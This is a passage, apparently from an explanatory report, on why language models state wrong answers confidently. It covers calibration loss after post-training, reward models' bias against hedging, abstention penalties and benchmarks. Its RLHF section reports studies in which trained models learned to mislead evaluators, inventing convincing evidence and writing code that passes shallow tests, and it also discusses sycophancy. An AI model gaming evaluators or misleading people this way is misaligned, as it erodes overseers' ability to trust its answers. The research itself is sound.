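Miao and Kearns deliberately created a mismatch by repeating a small part of the training data. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are built more like today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased false statements, and repeating them early cut false statements by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making models write more of what they have learned well. This reduces errors without teaching a model to say when it doesn't know.

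### Calibration before and after post-training

In 2023, OpenAI published plots of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning its confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Later work comparing open models with their base versions has found the same pattern.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their chat versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It measured confidence as the probability each model gave to each option.

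| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 7 points | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 4 | 24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 4 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 6 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 10 | 25 |

Every chat model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base version. On average, expected calibration error rose from 6 points to 22. Most of the increase remained when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the chat models the same plain prompt as the base models, so the chat format explains only a small part of it.

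*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models can be calibrated about whole answers even though training scores only tokens. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but only 60% accurate, lowering the probability of its most likely answers would reduce the training loss. Training should therefore make this correction, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to reach each answer.

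They tested this in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident, because the most common answer was usually right but often made up only a modest share of the responses. Many chat models were overconfident.

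Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version also trained on human preferences. The third was poorly calibrated. The first two, which had been trained with the cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated, which suggests that the type of training caused the difference. A training signal that rewards preferred answers is not a proper scoring rule, so it need not produce calibrated probabilities.

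However, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that every stage of post-training, including fine-tuning on examples, harmed calibration in the open model Olmo 2. It measured confidence differently, as the average probability of the tokens in an answer, which also depends on how the model words the answer. Fine-tuning on examples thus seems to harm calibration less than preference training does, but it can still do some harm.

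Tan and colleagues also had the base model assign probabilities to the chat model's answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions from 17 points to 3. On a set of real search queries, ECE fell from 45 points but was still 25, so a base model is a useful check on some questions but does not correct miscalibration in general.

### Are these outputs guesses or malfunctions?

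The Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that models invent answers because training rewards correct guesses and does not punish wrong ones. It compares the model to a student who fills in a random bubble on a multiple-choice test, who might gain a point and has nothing to lose. Most students would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay on the same principle, but a model has no such inhibition.

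A commenter at Astral Codex Ten replied that next-word training does penalise wrong predictions, with a larger penalty the less probability the model gave the actual next token, and that the model never commits to one token during this training. The birthday example supports the commenter's point. False certainty about the date raises the loss a great deal, but stating a date outright, as the training text does, does not add to the loss. The post's description better fits later training, if that training uses tests that score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero.

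Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes errors that look more like malfunctions. Researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes it decline to answer by default. When a question concerns a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, a "known answer" signal switches this circuit off. The model declined to answer a question about the invented name Michael Batkin, but when the researchers artificially activated the signal, it consistently answered that he plays chess. The same kind of error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

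Anthropic's method captures only part of what the model computes, so other errors may arise differently. In these cases, though, post-training had given the model a way to decline to answer, and that mechanism failed. The claim about chess is still a guess, but the model would not normally have stated it.

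## Reward models and their preference for assured wording

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a model, and only the one trained on human preferences was poorly calibrated. Preference training rewards an answer according to how much people would probably like it, and people often judge answers they cannot check. Researchers call the usual version *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

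### From pairs of answers to a reward

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a question and an answer. They then fit it to raters' choices between pairs of answers, using the *Bradley-Terry* formula from 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2, its chance is 88%. The loss on each pair is −ln of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice.

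Suppose raters compare answers about Kalai's birthday, which none of them knows. 70% prefer "3 July" to "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July", so the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the first answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The raters split evenly between "3 July" and the true date when both are stated plainly, so the loss is lowest when those two answers get equal rewards. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly therefore adds 0.85 for leaving out the hedge and nothing for being correct.

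The reward model is trained with the logarithmic score to predict which response the rater chose, rather than which response is correct. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that if sounding surer raises the reward, the language model does best by overstating its confidence, and nothing in the reward counteracts this.

### How training enlarges a small preference

The language model then trains to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the ideal result of this trade-off:

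new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Suppose the model originally gave the plain and hedged answers with equal probability. With β at 1, the plain answer's share rises to 70%, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β at 5, its odds grow by a factor of (7/3)⁵, or about 69, and its share rises to almost 99%. That leaves just over 1% for the hedged answer, which three in ten raters preferred.

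Kelly bettors' shares of the wealth change in the same way, but the multiplier here depends on a reward model's prediction of what people will approve of rather than on what happened.

Shapira and colleagues study *sycophancy*, agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main theorem covers any behaviour. Training makes a behaviour more common if, among the answers the original model already gives, those that show it tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, e^(βr), than those that don't. If the original model nearly always words its answers the same way, training has little to amplify. Something similar happens with *best-of-N* selection, which keeps whichever of several drafts the reward model scores highest and changes no weights.

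### What raters dislike

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the origin of this bias in four preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty, so they disliked hedges more than they liked certainty.

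An open reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with replies that opened in different ways, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. The model may have extrapolated badly, because these short replies were unlike most of the texts the raters had compared. But a language model trains on the reward model's scores rather than on the raters' mild preference.

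Raters have some reason to prefer assured wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40%, so a rater who can't check either answer does better on average by choosing the unhedged one. But using this preference as a reward is a problem, because a model can drop the hedge without improving the answer. In the same study, 75% of wrong answers already had no hedge.

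In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added hedges to answers and asked people and AI models whether the answers were correct. The people's verdicts followed correctness regardless of wording, but the AI judges marked hedged answers down, even though they had a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 48% when they were hedged. For the larger Llama 3 70B, acceptance fell only from 95% to 92%. Using an AI judge instead of human raters to check correctness can therefore introduce a bias against hedging.

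Users treat a statement without a hedge as confident. When Zhou and colleagues showed people only the beginning of an AI's reply, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on expressions of certainty. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. In a longer game, five confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds led players to make worse decisions in the remaining 30, although the AI's wording was reliable by then.

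### Tests on identical answers

Answers that people prefer may differ from those they reject in many ways besides wording. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, controlled for these differences by adding a high or a low confidence score to the same answer. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the version with the high score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Tulu 2 DPO, a language model trained on preference pairs without a separate reward model, showed the same bias.

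The bias has survived in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank four kinds of answer in this order:

1. right and plain
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

All five reward models preferred wrong answers stated plainly to the same answers with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on such rewards can get a higher reward by stating a guess as a fact.

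### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Besides dropping hedges, a model could learn to argue better for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general chat preferences. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests, to imitate evaluators, who tended to write only a few simple tests.

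The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chat preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
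| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF in all three settings, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

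In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the earlier paper shows about ordinary RLHF. They report that the code for the question task cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passages. The language model often couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main thing left to learn was persuasiveness.

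A replication reran the training with the chat-preference reward model. Under roughly the original paper's conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The replication then used a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave both that model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but restored the missing information. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so they concluded that no reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) had occurred. But Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, and this run doesn't rule that out. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues told them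 that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often cannot check long sources.

The disagreement is largely about how often raters are in that position. Preference training can make errors more persuasive when neither raters nor the reward model can check an answer, but it can make answers much more accurate when the reward model has the evidence. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF rewards the appearance of reliability and gives truth no influence, but the rise from 49% to 72% shows that this is too strong. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

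### Repairing the data or the reward

One approach is to improve the comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and recommends fact-checking, expert raters and retrieved evidence. These help make the comparisons reflect accuracy, but they also make each one more expensive.

Leng and colleagues devised two fixes that need no new labels. One of them, *PPO-M* (PPO is a common RL algorithm), fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each answer with high and low confidence scores attached. It trains the model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. This treats chosen answers as correct, so if raters chose a persuasive falsehood, the reward model learns to prefer the high-confidence copy of it.

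*PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. Let r be the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, a the running average of recent rewards, and s the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The adjusted reward is

r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

At zero stated confidence, the adjusted reward equals the average, a, however good or bad the answer is. At full confidence, it equals a + 2(r − a), which doubles the answer's distance from the average. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one.

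The adjusted reward in this formula is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 100% if it expects an above-average reward and zero if it expects a below-average one. Unlike the Kelly rule, the formula therefore does not favour moderate stakes. It is not a proper scoring rule, because it does not make 70% the best number to state for a model that is 70% sure.

Leng and colleagues tested both repairs on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives the Llama model's results on three of the six test sets when it answered without reasoning first. Each cell shows expected calibration error in percentage points, followed by accuracy.

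| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 21 / 72% | 46 / 41% | 86 / 12% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 17 / 76% | 43 / 47% | 88 / 11% |
| RLHF with confidence questions, no repair | 22 / 77% | 55 / 44% | 90 / 10% |
| PPO-M | 12 / 77% | 40 / 47% | 84 / 12% |
| PPO-C | 5 / 77% | 35 / 45% | 80 / 10% |

The third and fourth rows give the most informative comparison, because both models had to state their confidence during training and only the reward model differed. Repairing the reward model cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 22 points to 12. Ordinary RLHF did not consistently raise calibration error in this table, partly because it made the model more accurate on two of the three datasets.

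Neither repair did much to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the calibration error was 17 points with ordinary RLHF and 5 with PPO-C. But under both methods, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Most of the gain therefore came from bringing average confidence closer to overall accuracy. On GSM8K, the model was wrong about nine times in ten and remained extremely overconfident.

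PPO-M and PPO-C reduced general ability only slightly. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, the Llama model scored 14.6 after ordinary RLHF, 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues repaired the reward model without retraining it. Before the last layer computes a reward, the model represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers stated plainly, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction, p, associated with hedging. For each new answer, with list h, they removed the part that lies along p:

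h − α(p · h)p

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component. This repair reduced the bias in all five reward models. Afterwards, a reward model still preferred plain wording when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, but now preferred the hedge when it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

This selectivity matters because hedges help people only when they fall on wrong answers. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), when an AI partner hedged all of its wrong turns and none of its correct ones, people's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns changed little. When the system used its own uncertainty to choose where to hedge, 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong. Acceptance of the correct turns it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in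 this version were not statistically significant.

The projection was less reliable when answers carried a label of low, medium or high confidence. For one reward model, the correlation between its preferred label and the answer's correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with α at 1, but fell to almost zero with α at 1.5. For another, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 with α at 1. The direction evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as the bias, so developers would have to tune the repair for each reward model. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the repaired rewards, so the effect on confident errors is unknown.

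This method did not work well on two other biases, sycophancy and a weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models. Even on questions the reward models could answer correctly, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

Shapira and colleagues propose a different correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Since they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, measuring it requires prompts in which someone already knows that the user is wrong.

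## Penalising wrong answers and allowing "I don't know"

When developers already know the answer to a question, a program, or another model given the reference answer, can score replies without raters, so persuasive wording should not raise the score. Whether this discourages confident errors depends on the score for declining to answer.

### The abstention threshold

Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a chance p of being right therefore has an expected score of p if it answers and zero if it abstains. Even a random date has a one-in-365 chance of being Kalai's birthday, so the dates that DeepSeek-V3 invented had a slightly higher expected score than an honest "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that some answer always has a higher expected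 score than abstaining, whatever the model believes. If one of a finite number of answers must be right, at least one of them has a chance above zero of being right, and abstaining always scores zero.

They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. It uses a model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while the grading instructions put a fair reply with factual errors at 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a rule that favours guessing affects how models are trained as well as how they rank.

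Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. (L is the size of a penalty here, not a training loss.) The expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining still scores zero, so answering is better only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

| Penalty, L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
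| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model that is less than 75% sure of its answer scores higher on average by abstaining, just as it would with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. The idea dates back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should reject an input, which Kalai and colleagues cite.

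The penalty for a wrong answer is the same however confident the model was. At L = 3, the model loses three points whether it was 76% sure or 99.9% sure, whereas the logarithmic penalties would be 1.4 and 6.9. A threshold lets a model abstain, as a Kelly market does, but penalises a narrow misjudgement and a complete one equally. Rewards for stating a numerical confidence can distinguish the two.

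Someone also has to choose L. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. OpenAI's published guidance for its models, in the version they cite, only ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with any L above zero and so with any threshold.

### Stating the penalty in the question

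Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring rule in the prompt. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With a *closed rubric*, the prompt contains only the question.

A February 2026 test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple mitigation, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree.

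They report the closed-rubric scores at L = 0 and L = 1. Both scores come from the same answers, so the difference between them gives the error rate. These percentages are accurate to within a point or two:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with mitigation | Wrong, with mitigation | Abstained, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
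| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The mitigation removed about two-thirds of the errors from three models and a third from the fourth. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. At L = 1, it raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

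With an open rubric, the mitigation improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. This is partly by design, because when the prompt set the penalty at zero, the mitigation stopped abstaining and the model picked the better of its two answers. The mitigation can only switch like this if the prompt includes the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues argue for stating it.

Stating the rule in the prompt helped even without the mitigation. At L = 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined to answer a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess.

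At L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, which is worse than they would have scored by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A model's total is negative when its accuracy on the questions it attempts falls below the threshold, which is 75% at L = 3. Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 72% of its attempts under the closed rubric, and the same answers would have scored 0.71 − 3 × 0.28, or about −0.13, at L = 3. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

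Two smaller OpenAI models show how much accuracy can hide.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini looks like the better model, though it made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points. Roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

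Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, so a closed rubric, which hides the scoring from the model, is closer to ordinary use. It can also test whether a model infers the stakes from context. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves no place for hedged answers such as "I think it's 3 July, but check", which may be the most useful replies.

### From a penalty to a change in the weights

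A penalty on a test affects which model a developer chooses. To correct the model itself, the penalty has to reach the weights, usually through reinforcement learning. One common algorithm is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, and each answer with reward r gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

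Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with an update proportional to the advantage. The size of an answer's reward matters only relative to the rewards for the model's other answers to the same question.

The table gives the advantages in some possible groups of eight, with rewards of 1 for right, 0 for abstaining and −L for wrong.

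| Group of eight | L | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | Any | – | – | 0 |
| 1 abstained, 7 wrong | Any above 0 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 right, 6 wrong | Any | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstained, 6 wrong | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 1 abstained, 6 wrong | 1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 1 right, 1 abstained, 6 wrong | 9 | +1.85 | +1.61 | −0.58 |

If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Raising L from 1 to 1,000 changes the rewards and the mean by the same amount, so the advantages stay at zero.

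With one abstention and seven wrong answers, the mean is −7L/8 and the standard deviation is L√7/8. The abstention is 7L/8 above the mean, so its advantage is

(7L/8) ÷ (L√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The penalty for a wrong answer, L, cancels out when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, so a penalty of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 100. It also cancels when the group contains only right and wrong answers. The size of the penalty matters only when all three outcomes occur in the same group, and there it works as intended. At L = 0, training discourages abstaining as much as being wrong, and at L = 9 it encourages abstaining almost as much as being right.

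If the model is always confidently wrong on a question, every group looks like the first row and produces no training signal. The error then survives however long training continues, unless training on other questions happens to change it. In a Kelly market, by contrast, the bettor who is surest of a falsehood loses the most.

A model that abstains 1% of the time on such a question does a little better. About 8% of its groups of eight will contain at least one abstention, since 1 − 0.99⁸ is 0.077. In those groups, nearly all of the correction comes from the abstention. Suppose a single token determines whether the model answers or abstains. The push on a sampled token's score is its advantage multiplied by one minus its probability. For a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, that is −0.38 × 0.01, or about −0.004. For the abstention, it is 2.65 × 0.99, or about 2.62.

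Next-word training makes its largest corrections when the model is confidently wrong, because the text supplies the token that the model failed to predict. In RL, the model must produce a better response itself before training can reinforce it.

Some later versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The push in a group of wrong answers and abstentions then grows with L, but a group of eight wrong answers still produces no push. PPO, an older method, can compare each reward with a prediction from a second network, the *critic*, instead of the group mean. Eight wrong answers then have negative advantages if the critic predicted higher rewards, though the signal fades as the critic learns to predict low rewards. Developers can also fine-tune the model on examples of abstaining before RL, so that at least some sampled groups contain an abstention.

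### Training with a reward for abstaining

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a penalty for wrong answers that varied between problems. For each training problem, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1, told the model to answer only if it was more than t confident, and included the matching penalty, t ÷ (1 − t), in the prompt. They wanted one model that could adjust to whatever threshold a user chose.

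The model was trained on mathematics problems and tested on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. It gave fewer wrong answers as training went on, but it did not learn to follow the threshold t, and abstained about as often at every value. At t = 0, where guessing could not lower its reward, it still abstained too much and often got fewer answers right than a model trained with ordinary right/wrong rewards. At t = 1, where it should have answered only when certain, it still gave some wrong answers. The ratio of right to wrong answers did not rise with t.

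Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalty may also have cancelled out, if their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards as the original does. On a hard problem where a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, prompts with t = 0.05 and t = 0.95 would then push the model equally hard towards abstaining. The model would learn to abstain on hard problems without learning to use the threshold. But without the division, one prompt in a hundred would have a penalty above 99 and could outweigh the rest. Wu and colleagues did not test either explanation. They had more success when the model stated its confidence as a number and a separate rule compared that number with t.

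Excessive abstention can also be hard to undo. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on one kind of question. At L = 1, it scores higher by abstaining than by answering. Once it abstains in nearly every sample, most groups contain eight rewards of zero and again produce no training signal. The model might later become able to answer 80% of these questions correctly, but training would rarely sample an answer it could reward.

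A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model abstains on the right questions. Wu and colleagues propose checking how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined. At a threshold of t, that share should be below t. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-5-mini would pass if it declined the questions behind its extra guesses, since only about one in ten of those guesses was right, but a model that could have correctly answered 70% of the questions it declined would fail.

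### AA-Omniscience

The best-known current test with a penalty for wrong answers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, which is less precise than stating the penalty.

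A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or a partly right answer earns zero. The net score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. Since L is 1, answering pays whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers that were not fully right

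The hallucination rate here is the share of a model's failures, not of all its answers, in which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partially correct one. A model with 40% right, 30% wrong and 30% abstentions has a hallucination rate of 50%. One with 80% right, 12% wrong and 8% abstentions has a rate of 60%, although it makes fewer than half as many errors.

When Jackson and colleagues published the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13 points by getting 53% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't get right, or about 41% of all the questions.

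Scores have risen substantially since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, on 1 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The ranking by accuracy was different. Fable 5.1 came first with 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Carbon had 11%, and Command A+, which was not among the leaders on either of the other measures, had 14%.

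The published figures are enough to work out roughly how often two of the leaders were right, wrong or neither.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Abstained or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score (L = 1) | 54 | 46 |
| Same answers scored at L = 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon, but when it did not get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On these answers, Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon would score higher with any larger penalty. This assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told the penalty, but the SimpleQA experiment suggests that models do change it somewhat.

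At L = 1, a model can also become much more willing to guess and still raise its net score if it gains enough knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the earlier version of the test, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

### Developers' own error rates

Developers publish their own error rates, usually from tests that outsiders cannot run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for its September 2026 flagship model, gives an error rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The page gives no accuracy or abstention rate for the same test, so some of the improvement could come from the model abstaining more often.

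The figures also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate had fallen from 4.2% to 2% within hours, then returned to 4.2%. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said that OpenAI's technical report on Astra barely describes the benchmark and omits the number of questions. Astra had a lower error rate than Sol in every published version, but it is hard to know what 4.2% means for someone using the model.

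Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, as in an earlier Anthropic system card, then right and wrong answers increased by about the same amount. That change makes almost no difference to the score at L = 1 but would lower it considerably at L = 3.

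Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A penalty for wrong answers is best suited to errors like these, because an unsure model will probably abstain in some of its samples, and RL can then reinforce those abstentions.

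## Training models to state how sure they are

If a model states its confidence as a number, developers can make the penalty for a wrong answer depend on that number, and users can decide which answers to check. But this kind of training can also encourage wrong answers, because the easiest way for a model to state its confidence accurately is to give an answer that is certainly wrong and report zero confidence in it.

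### Adjusting confidence after training

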